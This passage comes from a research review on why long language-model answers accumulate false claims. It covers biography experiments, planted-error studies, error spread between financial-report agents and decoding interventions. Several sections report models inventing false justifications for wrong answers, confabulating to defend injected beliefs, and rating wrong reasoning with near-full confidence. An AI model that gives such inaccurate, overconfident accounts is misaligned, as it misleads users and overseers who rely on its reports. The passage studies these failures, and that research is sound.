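Here x_t is the label of claim t, and x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that biography. The upper sum runs over all pairs of claims k places apart, and the lower one over all claims. A value of zero means that an error gives no information about the claim k places later. The average was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart. For biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, the values for neighbouring claims were about 0.10 and 0.18, and those for claims further apart were again almost zero.

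In a simple model, a claim is false with probability a after a true claim and b after a false one, and the correlation between neighbouring claims is b − a. If that correlation is 0.1 and 9.5% of claims are unsupported, a is about 8.6% and b about 18.6%, so a false claim roughly doubles the risk that the next one is false. But the error rate would still be 8.6% without this dependence, so propagation of this kind adds less than one percentage point. It also reaches nearly its full effect by the third claim, well inside a 100-word answer, so it can't explain why 500-word answers have higher error rates.

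Even 0.1 may overstate the causal effect, since neighbouring claims can also both be wrong when they are parts of the same mistake or are about the same obscure subject.

The method could also miss propagation, because it compares each claim with the average for its own biography. Suppose a model confuses two people with the same name in its first claim, and as a result 40% of the later claims are false, in no particular order. The correlation would be close to zero at every distance, even though the first error led to many others.

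### A falsified first sentence

To look for such damage, Zhao and colleagues made a false version of each biography's first sentence and had GPT-4o write the rest from both the original and the false version. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
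| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The second sentence became half a point less accurate, but the text after the opening became slightly more accurate overall. The continuations also contained fewer claims, 58.6 on average instead of 60.4, so the model seems to have left out some details.

This is good evidence that small errors at the start of a biography do little harm, but it is a mild test of whether errors spread. In the falsified sentences, 83% of the claims were still supported. A date of birth that is off by a year also has little effect on later sentences, since the person can still have the same profession, films and awards. An opening that got the profession wrong would be a stronger test, because later sentences would need many more false claims to stay consistent with it.

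### Longer context, or more on one topic

Length might also reduce accuracy simply because the model has to take more words into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in about 200 words, and they scored only this section. As the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words, precision in the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose from 92.49% at about 150 words to 92.79% at about 450.

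The result also counts against propagation, because a longer first section usually contains more of the model's own false claims, yet the career section that followed was no less accurate. However, errors about someone's childhood may have little effect on an account of their career, and 500 words is short compared with the reports that models now write.

The remaining explanation was facts exhaustion, meaning that a model runs short of reliable facts about a topic. If this happens, 400 words on one part of a person's life should be less accurate than 200 words on each of two parts. GPT-4o wrote two 400-word answers in each condition. In the single-topic condition, each answer covered one topic, such as early life or career. In the two-topic condition, each answer spent 200 words on each topic, and the two answers covered the topics in opposite orders. Both conditions therefore had the same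 answer length and the same number of words per topic.

Covering two topics gave higher precision for every pair, by 2.25 to 2.86 points. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. The answers were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. The first experiment is consistent with this, since its 500-word general biographies scored 90.5%, well above these narrower 400-word answers.

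Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the primary cause of the decline. The experiment shows that going deeper into one topic lowers precision, but it doesn't fully separate exhaustion from propagation within a topic, which would also make single-topic answers worse. For example, a false claim about which school someone attended could lead to several more errors about their education, but it would have less influence once the text moved on to their career. The near-zero correlations beyond neighbouring claims count against this explanation. The falsified first sentences are weak evidence against it, because a wrong birth date has few consequences within any topic.

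One of Zhao and colleagues' examples also fits the word "exhaustion" poorly. In a 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which is wrong. Its 100-word biography had him in that post from February 2010. The model produced a different date when the surrounding text changed, rather than running out of dates to give. Uncertain recall could raise the error rate in long answers even where the model has the right fact available. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred exhaustion from the model's outputs and could not examine its knowledge directly.

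### How far the results can be trusted

BAFE misjudges about one claim in ten, and the measured differences are small by comparison. It may also reject more true claims in long answers, where the details are more obscure. If it wrongly rejected about five more claims per hundred in the added text than in a short answer, that alone would explain the gap between 94.5% and 89.5%. The same bias could favour the two-topic answers, which cover each topic in less depth. BAFE's validation gives only one overall figure for agreement with people, so it can't show whether its accuracy differs between early and late claims.

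Asking for a particular length can also change what the model writes about. In tests on LongFact prompts, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that an instruction about length and structure, with a 256-token limit, cut the hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. In a base model, which doesn't follow such instructions, the rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. These rates apply to whole answers, so shorter text may explain part of the fall, but the instruction may also have led the models to make different claims. Some of the difference in precision between GPT-4o's 100-word and 500-word biographies may likewise come from which claims the model includes at each length.

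The length experiment and every other test except the correlation test used only GPT-4o, partly because they depend on a model that writes roughly as many words as the prompt requests. GPT-4o's successors may know more about lesser-known people, and so run out of reliable knowledge later in an answer, or they may be better at leaving out what they don't know.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with exact answers, such as multiplying matrices. A program can generate the correct answers in advance, so grading doesn't depend on a fallible checker. Amit and colleagues altered individual items in partly written answers and found that earlier errors and the length of the answer so far each caused later errors, though length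 had a limited effect. Both causes differ from the facts exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in biographies, which can't explain these errors because the last entry in a matrix is no more obscure than the first.

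## Experiments that plant an early error

Researchers test whether an early error causes later ones by putting a false statement into the text a model is continuing, then comparing what it writes next with what it writes after the unaltered text. This rules out the possibility that an obscure subject caused both the early error and the later ones.

Planting errors doesn't measure how often models make them in ordinary prose. The results also depend on what the model is writing. Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of biographies and found little effect on the rest of the text. Most of the experiments below found much larger effects, and many of them used puzzles or arithmetic, where each step depends on the one before.

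### A wrong first word and a false justification

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They didn't plant errors themselves. They wrote yes/no questions that models tend to get wrong in the very first word, and then examined how the models justified their wrong answers. There were three sets of 500 questions:

| Set | Question | Correct answer | False claim that a wrong answer needs |
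|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? | Always yes | A factorisation |
| Senators | Did any US senator from this state attend this college? | Always no | A senator who did both |
| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can one get from this city to that one? | Always no | A flight that isn't on the list |

GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason (the product is 9685). In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues count a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejects it when asked about it separately. They infer that the model generated the claim to be consistent with its earlier wrong answer, not because of a gap in its knowledge.

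The models commit early because people usually say yes or no before they explain. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. But a model does only limited computation for each token, and theoretical work suggests that this is too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through a list of flights. The first word is therefore partly a guess. That word stays in the model's input as it writes the explanation, and any explanation that fits a wrong answer has to be false.

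ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B in the 2024 version of the paper, and it recognised 94%. These figures are averages over the three sets, and the results varied widely between sets. ChatGPT rejected 97% of the flights it had invented but only 37% of its false factorisations.

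The recognition rates may be too high. When the researchers asked whether a number was divisible by one of the proposed factors, the right answer was always "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would seem to recognise its errors. GPT-4 may have had this tendency. In a rerun in March 2024, it denied that 494 of the 500 primes were prime, far worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report no matching test with true factors or real flights.

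Two of the three question sets are puzzles, and only the senator set resembles the claims about people in a biography. In one wrong answer from that set, GPT-4 said that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, then named John P. Hale. It correctly wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but falsely added that he went on to Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately, it said his college was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. GPT-4 also claimed that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth, but it confirmed this when asked separately and gave a graduation year, so this was an ordinary factual error with no sign of snowballing. GPT-4 recognised 74% of its false claims about senators, compared with more than 90% in each of the puzzle sets.

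Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the models reasoned before answering, cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, and neither made any mistakes about senators. Llama 2's error rate stayed at 67%. False steps in the reasoning still led to further errors. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and its next step relied on the one that didn't exist. Of the 58 wrong answers that GPT-4 still gave, 55 contained a snowballed claim.

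The improvement also depended on the questions being simple. When each question combined three of the original kind, such as asking about three numbers at once, step-by-step prompting left ChatGPT with a 60% error rate and GPT-4 with 57%. Both models again committed to an answer too early. Changing the method for picking tokens didn't help either. More random sampling left error rates about as high as before. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, lowered Llama 2's errors on primes but raised them on senators, leaving its overall error rate unchanged.

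### Replacing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether correcting the first error in an answer improves the rest, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. They took 111 wrong answers to questions about little-known facts from three models, one of them a reasoning model, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

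Sadi and colleagues also replaced the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact, and this helped about as much as correcting it. The difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.38), although 111 answers are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the correct fact. The correctness of the new fact therefore can't explain most of the improvement, which makes the benefit of correction weaker evidence of propagation than it looks when taken alone. One possible explanation for the improvement is selection. The researchers had picked answers that had already gone wrong, and any change to the text gives the model a fresh attempt, which will sometimes turn out better.

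The models also had less accurate information about their subjects than those in the snowballing experiment. When asked for the first fact separately, they got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they weren't building on a claim that they could have identified as false. Nearly half of the answers still contained a later error after the correction, as one would expect if the model had little information about the subject.

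In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted false statements, such as a wrong capital city, in short texts and asked models about them. They compared two model families trained on the same data: Pythia, which uses attention, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a compressed internal state. At the largest size, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 650 of 666 trials and Mamba in 566. The rates are high partly because the prompt included worked examples telling the models to answer only from the text. Both families generate text token by token, so that alone doesn't determine how readily a model adopts a false statement.

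### A running sum with mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task in which neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could cause errors. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the model should answer 88 and then 57.

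They scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model wrote 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, an answer of 70 counts as correct. The measure therefore ignores mistakes carried forward from earlier turns, so a fall in accuracy means the model is making new mistakes more often.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn kept falling. Either the growing length of the chat or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong, while keeping the length and format of the chat the same.

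Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors. The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

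Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the thinking from earlier turns is removed from the chat, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The thinking they read didn't refer back to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models, which have no thinking mode, still self-conditioned when asked to write out their steps.

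This result is encouraging, but the task makes recovery unusually easy. The dictionary and all the words named so far are still in the chat, so a thinking model can ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again. When a model has given someone the wrong birthplace, its input usually contains nothing it could use to work out the right one.

Sinha and colleagues also tested three remedies that need no further training:

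- **Removing old turns.** Gemma 3 12B kept going for much longer when its context held only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total is all the model needs from the past, which is rarely true of a long document.
- **Prompting for self-verification.** At each turn, the prompt told the model to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
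- **Majority voting.** Gemma 3 12B answered each turn several times, using about as many tokens in total as it would to write out its steps, and the most common answer won. Accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below what writing out the steps achieved.

Deleting mistakes from a model's history may also backfire when the model acts on the world, for example by editing files. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning alter a chat with nothing outside it. If a wrong edit is still in the file, the cleaned history no longer matches the file.

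To see whether self-conditioning matters outside their task, Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed runs by AI agents. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on online shopping tasks and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough judgments about failed runs only, with no planted errors for comparison. An agent can also repeat a failed action without the first failure having caused the second.

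### One wrong value that never goes away

An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and number each one. Left alone, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of its numbers about 100 steps into each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

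Under the scoring rule for the running sum, none of those later numbers would count as a new mistake, because the model correctly added one each time, even though every number was false. An error in a biography could persist in the same way, with a wrong date of birth leading to a wrong age at each later event, even if the model is no more likely than before to get unrelated facts wrong.

A reminder of the correct count before each message fixed the numbering within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder version, Serval also inserted irrelevant text before each message, which by itself was enough to cause counting errors. With a single reminder after the first error, the count recovered and stayed correct to the end in only 4 of the 15 runs that had an error. The reminders came from a program that had the true count, and someone writing about an obscure person may have no such source.

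### Newer models and reasoning models

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in chats with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest commercial model in the planted-error experiments described here. In one version, the chat showed the model giving a wrong answer, and the user asked the same question again. In another, the user suggested the wrong answer. With these mistakes in the chat, performance dropped by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and by 40% on coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and had up to 2,048 tokens of thinking in this test, so a limited amount of thinking doesn't seem to guarantee protection.

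Each turn of the running sum has a new answer, but here the question stays the same, so the model can go wrong just by copying. The coding problems were also ones the model had failed on its first attempt, which may have made it easier to mislead.

Nam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train small open models on chats that contained artificial mistakes. These models did 43% to 60% better in bad contexts than models trained the same way without the mistakes. This supports the exposure-bias explanation, in which models handle errors badly because they have rarely had to continue after one. It also suggests that developers can reduce the problem, at least for questions whose answers a program can check.

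Whether a model accepts a planted claim can depend on who appears to have made it. In an experiment reported in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Qwen 72B accepted a false claim in a maths problem 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared as the model's own thought, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or the model's stored memory. Each setting had only 30 trials, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The paper attributes the gap to chat training, which gives models much practice in responding to other people's statements and little in criticising their own thoughts. However, Nam and colleagues found that users' suggestions also mislead models.

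A correct final answer from a reasoning model doesn't show that the model noticed a planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a biology question with a false claim planted in the reasoning, that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main site of energy production. The model may correct the claim, adopt it and answer wrongly, or reason about mitochondria as if the claim weren't there. A test that scores only final answers would count the last case as recovery.

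*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often gave the right answer even though a planted error had corrupted their thinking. In one variant of the test, the model can't see the question when it writes its answer and has only the corrupted thinking to work from. This checks whether the model recovered from the error within its thinking or just disregarded that thinking when it answered. For long factual answers, such resilience helps only with errors made while thinking, because a false sentence in the answer itself becomes part of the text that the reader sees.

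A model's internal activity may also show signs of an error that its words don't reveal. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to predict whether a piece of reasoning was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a random wrong example as more suspect than a random correct one 95% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the figure was 0.85. Yet the models' ratings of their own confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning, only slightly below the 4.87 for correct reasoning. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can produce a claim and reject it elsewhere. But Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the internal signal to correct the errors.

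Telling a model where its error is doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had gotten wrong, even after being told where the error was. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), experimenters altered models' internal activity so that, for example, a model treated a request about a cellphone as one about a quark. Warnings almost never restored the true topic, even when the warning named it. At best, some models mentioned both topics. This intervention is much harsher than planting a false sentence in the text, because it also changed how models read the warning.

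### False figures passed between agents

Some systems divide the work on a long report among several models, or agents, each of which works from the previous one's text. An error can then spread without any model having to stay consistent with its own earlier text, because the next agent treats the text it receives as correct. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this spread in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency without seeing the filings.

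They planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%. In their example, a false cost figure for Boeing leads the analyst to calculate an 8.3% increase, which the writer attributes to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer then approves the passage because it is consistent.

In one experiment, Singh and Pawar compared a chain without checks to one in which a program compared the figures with reference values after each handover and told the next agent about any corrections. The share of planted figures still in the text was:

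| Output of | No checks | Checks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Without checks, the analyst kept about 95% of the false figures it received. The writer then kept about 71% of those, and the reviewer kept 92% of the figures the writer had kept. The writer removed the most, perhaps because a short narrative has no room for every number. The reviewer removed very few, even though its job was to find problems.

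Singh and Pawar report that 24.6% of errors escaped the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. They conclude that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. But these rates appear to be shares of all 346 planted figures, including those that earlier checks had already removed, and so to overstate how often the later checks failed. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still present at the third check, so it couldn't have caught many more than that. It flagged 10.7% of the total, or about 43% of those that remained. That is lower than the first check's rate of about 78% of the figures present, but still a substantial share.

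They also report that a single check at the end reduced survival only from 60.7% to 58.4%, and argue that timing matters more than the method of checking. But their final check could only flag errors, not correct them. In another of their experiments, a similar program detected 92% of the planted figures at the start and still detected 67% in the final text. Checking early does seem to be better, but a final check that could correct errors might have removed many of them.

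Early checking matters more when no reference values are available. GPT-4o, auditing without access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A cost that is off by 13% looks plausible for a large company, and the surrounding explanation makes it look more plausible. Singh and Pawar didn't test changes below 5%, which would probably be harder to catch. Their survival rates also exclude the new false claims that the agents built on the planted numbers, such as Boeing's supposed supply chain problems.

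## Whether one false claim makes the next more likely

Planted errors can lead a model to make further errors, but many of the mistakes a model makes on its own in ordinary writing are largely unrelated to what follows. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link between neighbouring errors in biographies. By contrast, Chakrabarti (2026) concluded in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that each false claim makes the next more likely and that "bigger models snowball mistakes faster".

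Chakrabarti studied eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, all with thinking switched off. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models wrote biographies of 64 people from the FActScore set, answers to 401 prompts from an extended version of LongFact, and descriptions of 48 subjects that people had raised in real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's model Claude then split these texts into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported, using web searches for the first two sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

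### Error rates at the start and end of an answer

For each model and set of prompts, Chakrabarti fitted a curve for the probability p that a claim is false, given its position in the answer (0 for the start, 1 for the end):

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · position + u.

The term u is a separate adjustment for each answer, so that a generally difficult subject doesn't look like an effect of position. The curve gives a starting error rate, p(0), and a relative rise by the end, (p(1) − p(0)) / p(0). These are the results for biographies, with the last two columns worked out from the first two:

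| Model | False at start | Relative rise | False at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

Chakrabarti's main result is that the rise in error rate within an answer grows up to 39-fold with model size, from 5.8% for the 1.7B model to 229.6% for the 32B model. But these are relative increases, so they are limited by the starting rate. If 97% of a model's claims are false at the start, its error rate can rise by at most 3%, while a rate of 13.8% could rise by more than 600%.

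The coefficient β₁ is a fairer basis for comparison because it describes how the odds of a false claim change from the start of an answer to the end, whatever the starting rate. If β₁ is 1.2, the odds multiply by 3.3. A starting rate of 97% then rises to 99.1%, a relative increase of 2%, while a rate of 13.8% rises to 34.7%, a relative increase of 151%. In the biographies, β₁ shows no steady trend with model size. It is highest for the 4B model, at 1.78, and is 1.65 for the 32B model. On the LongFact prompts, it tends to increase with size, from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.14 for the largest, and it is also higher for the larger OLMo-3 and Llama models than for the smaller ones. This is some evidence that larger models lose more accuracy within an answer, but the trend is far weaker than 39-fold.

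The relative rise also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When Chakrabarti fitted a straight line to the same biographies, the 32B model started at 20.3% and rose by 22.3 points, a relative rise of 110% instead of 230%. The 4B model had the steepest line. The biographies contained only 4.5 to 8.3 claims on average, depending on the model, so there is little data on the start and end of each biography.

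Facts exhaustion would also make the error rate rise, and the adjustment u doesn't account for a model stating the best-known facts about each subject first. Chakrabarti tried to rule out missing knowledge by splitting the 48 chatbot subjects into those with and without a Wikipedia page. The decline was statistically significant in 10 of the 11 models for subjects with a page and in 6 for subjects without one. But a Wikipedia page contains obscure facts as well as famous ones, so a model could run out of facts it knows reliably in either group.

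### The risk after a false claim and after a true one

Chakrabarti looked for propagation more directly by comparing the claims that follow false claims with those that follow true ones. The relative risk is

RR = P(next claim false | this claim false) / P(next claim false | this claim true).

A value of 1 means that an error gives no information about the next claim. Chakrabarti calculated it for four Qwen3 models on the LongFact prompts, using only answers that contained both true and false claims:

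| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Relative risk rises with each increase in model size, but the difference in percentage points hardly changes after 1.7B. Relative risk keeps rising because its denominator, the error rate after true claims, is lower in larger models. In the two-state model of dependent claims, the difference equals the fraction of errors that dependence adds. That fraction is about a fifth for the three larger models, so they don't seem to differ much in how strongly errors propagate.

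The trend with size also depends on how the software picks tokens. These answers were sampled at random. In a rerun on 32 prompts where the models always output their most probable token, the relative risk was 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79 for the models from 0.6B to 14B. All the values are above 1, but the middle-sized model has the highest. With so few prompts, some of that variation is probably noise.

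Chakrabarti controlled for difficult topics by using mixed answers, leaving out those that were entirely true or entirely false. If a model is very accurate on one subject and very inaccurate on another, its false claims will mostly follow other false claims, even if no claim influences the next. Using mixed answers removes the most extreme cases. For Qwen3 8B, this reduced the relative risk from 2.85 to 1.71.

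It can't remove the whole problem, because an answer about a difficult subject usually contains at least one true claim. Consider an invented model in which errors never propagate. Three in ten subjects are hard, and each claim about them has a 75% chance of being false. For the other seven, the chance is 13%. Each answer has eight independent claims, about as many as Claude found in 256-token answers from Qwen3 8B. The invented model comes close to the real one:

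| Answers | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, all | 23% | 65% | 2.85 |
| No propagation, all | 20% | 57% | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed only | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |
| No propagation, mixed only | 30% | 53% | 1.77 |

Differences between subjects could produce a relative risk of 1.7 without propagation, even in mixed answers, though this doesn't show that Qwen3's errors are independent. The labels could also inflate the figure if Claude's verdict on one claim influences its verdict on the next.

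### Changing the model's choices during generation

Because correlations leave this doubt, Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. At each token, a larger model from the same family read the same text and computed its own probabilities. For a possible next token x, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_stronger(x).

δ is positive when the smaller model gives the token more probability than the stronger one does. The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models disagree overall. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "decoding risk". It is high when, among the tokens the smaller model might pick, the stronger model gives some much less probability than the smaller model does and others much more.

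Chakrabarti hypothesizes that this variance drives propagation because the model picks a token that the stronger model considers unlikely, and later tokens have to fit it. The variance did jump at the first false claim. Its square root then fell back with a half-life of 3.4 to 4.6 tokens, whereas the model's own uncertainty fell back within one token. But claims in these answers were around 30 tokens apart, so most of the jump would be over before the next claim. In Qwen3 8B, the square root of the variance rose from 0.75 before the false claim to a peak of 1.51, then settled at 0.82, slightly above where it started.

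The intervention reduced the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed. It started when the smaller model gave the stronger model's favourite token much less probability than the stronger model did, by a margin at least two standard deviations above its usual level. For two tokens, it then replaced the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_model(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from the average, in either direction, and the program chose λ to cut the variance to a half or three quarters of its original level. It chose ν to keep the average at μ.

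Suppose a model is about to name the city where a composer studied, and the program cuts the variance to three quarters:

| City | Model | Stronger model | Model after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 60% | 40% | 74% |
| Graz | 20% | 52% | 16% |
| Linz | 20% | 8% | 10% |

Linz and Graz both become less likely, Linz because the stronger model rates it much lower and Graz because the stronger model rates it much higher. If the right answer is Graz, this makes things slightly worse. The method therefore doesn't just copy the stronger model's answer, and by the KL measure the new probabilities are never closer to the stronger model's than the old ones. Any improvement has to come from avoiding unusual disagreements.

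Chakrabarti compared each altered answer with one that the model wrote from the same random draws without the change. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell for all six models:

| Model | Without the change | With the change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
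| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by no more than 10%, so the models didn't improve by saying less. However, Chakrabarti tried several strengths and starting points and reported whichever worked best for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The Qwen3 and OLMo-3 experiments each started from only about 20 answers. For Qwen3 4B, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 2 to 31 percentage points.

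One comparison supports the variance explanation. Settings meant to increase the variance brought no clear benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, so disturbing the text doesn't seem to be enough to reduce false claims. Those settings did reduce false claims in the two Llama models, but Chakrabarti explains that a limit in the program had turned the intended increase into a decrease, so there is no clean comparison for Llama.

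Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't measure propagation. The program changed between 15 and 48 tokens per answer on average, and some of these were probably in the later claims. Those claims may have been true more often because the program changed them directly, rather than because it stopped an earlier error from spreading.

### Altering only the text between two claims

A narrower test comes closer to isolating the effect of one false claim on the next. Chakrabarti selected answers with two false claims in a row and altered only the tokens between them, leaving the first claim in place. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and the strength of the change.

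The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because Chakrabarti had picked answers in which the second claim was false. The failure rate without the change was therefore 100% by design, and any change that led the model to write a different claim could only improve on it. Sadi and colleagues also picked answers that had already gone wrong, but they had a control, in which they inserted a different wrong fact. Chakrabarti's narrower test had none. A rough substitute is how often the claim after a false one is true anyway in mixed answers:

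| Model | Second false claims prevented | Claims after a false one that are true anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21–28% | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50–52% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33–39% | 50% |

Letting the model write the next claim again without any correction might therefore have prevented about as many errors. The benchmark is imperfect because the selected answers were probably harder than average, and a small change to the linking words doesn't always produce a new claim. Randomly altering the same tokens by the same amount would have been a better control.

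Chakrabarti acknowledges that the intervention shows the most such a method could achieve and isn't a practical tool, since using it requires running the stronger model as well. The results also rely on Claude's labels, which no person checked. Chakrabarti offers independent support from a signal based on the disagreement between the two models. It matched the labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, which is better than guessing but too weak to rule out systematic mistakes by Claude.

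### How far the two studies of neighbouring errors conflict

Chakrabarti's results and those of Zhao and colleagues conflict less when expressed in the same units. Zhao's correlation between neighbouring claims corresponds to the difference column in Chakrabarti's relative-risk table. The correlation was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. The latter is close to the difference of 21 points, or 0.21, for Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size. GPT-4o's correlation also implies that a false claim roughly doubles the risk that the next one is false, a higher relative risk than any in Chakrabarti's mixed answers. When errors are rare, the same data can produce a small correlation and a large ratio.

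The practical effect differs between the models because their error rates differ. If all the dependence in Qwen3 8B were causal, it would raise the share of false claims from 29% to about 37%. Under the same assumption, it would add less than one percentage point in GPT-4o's biographies.

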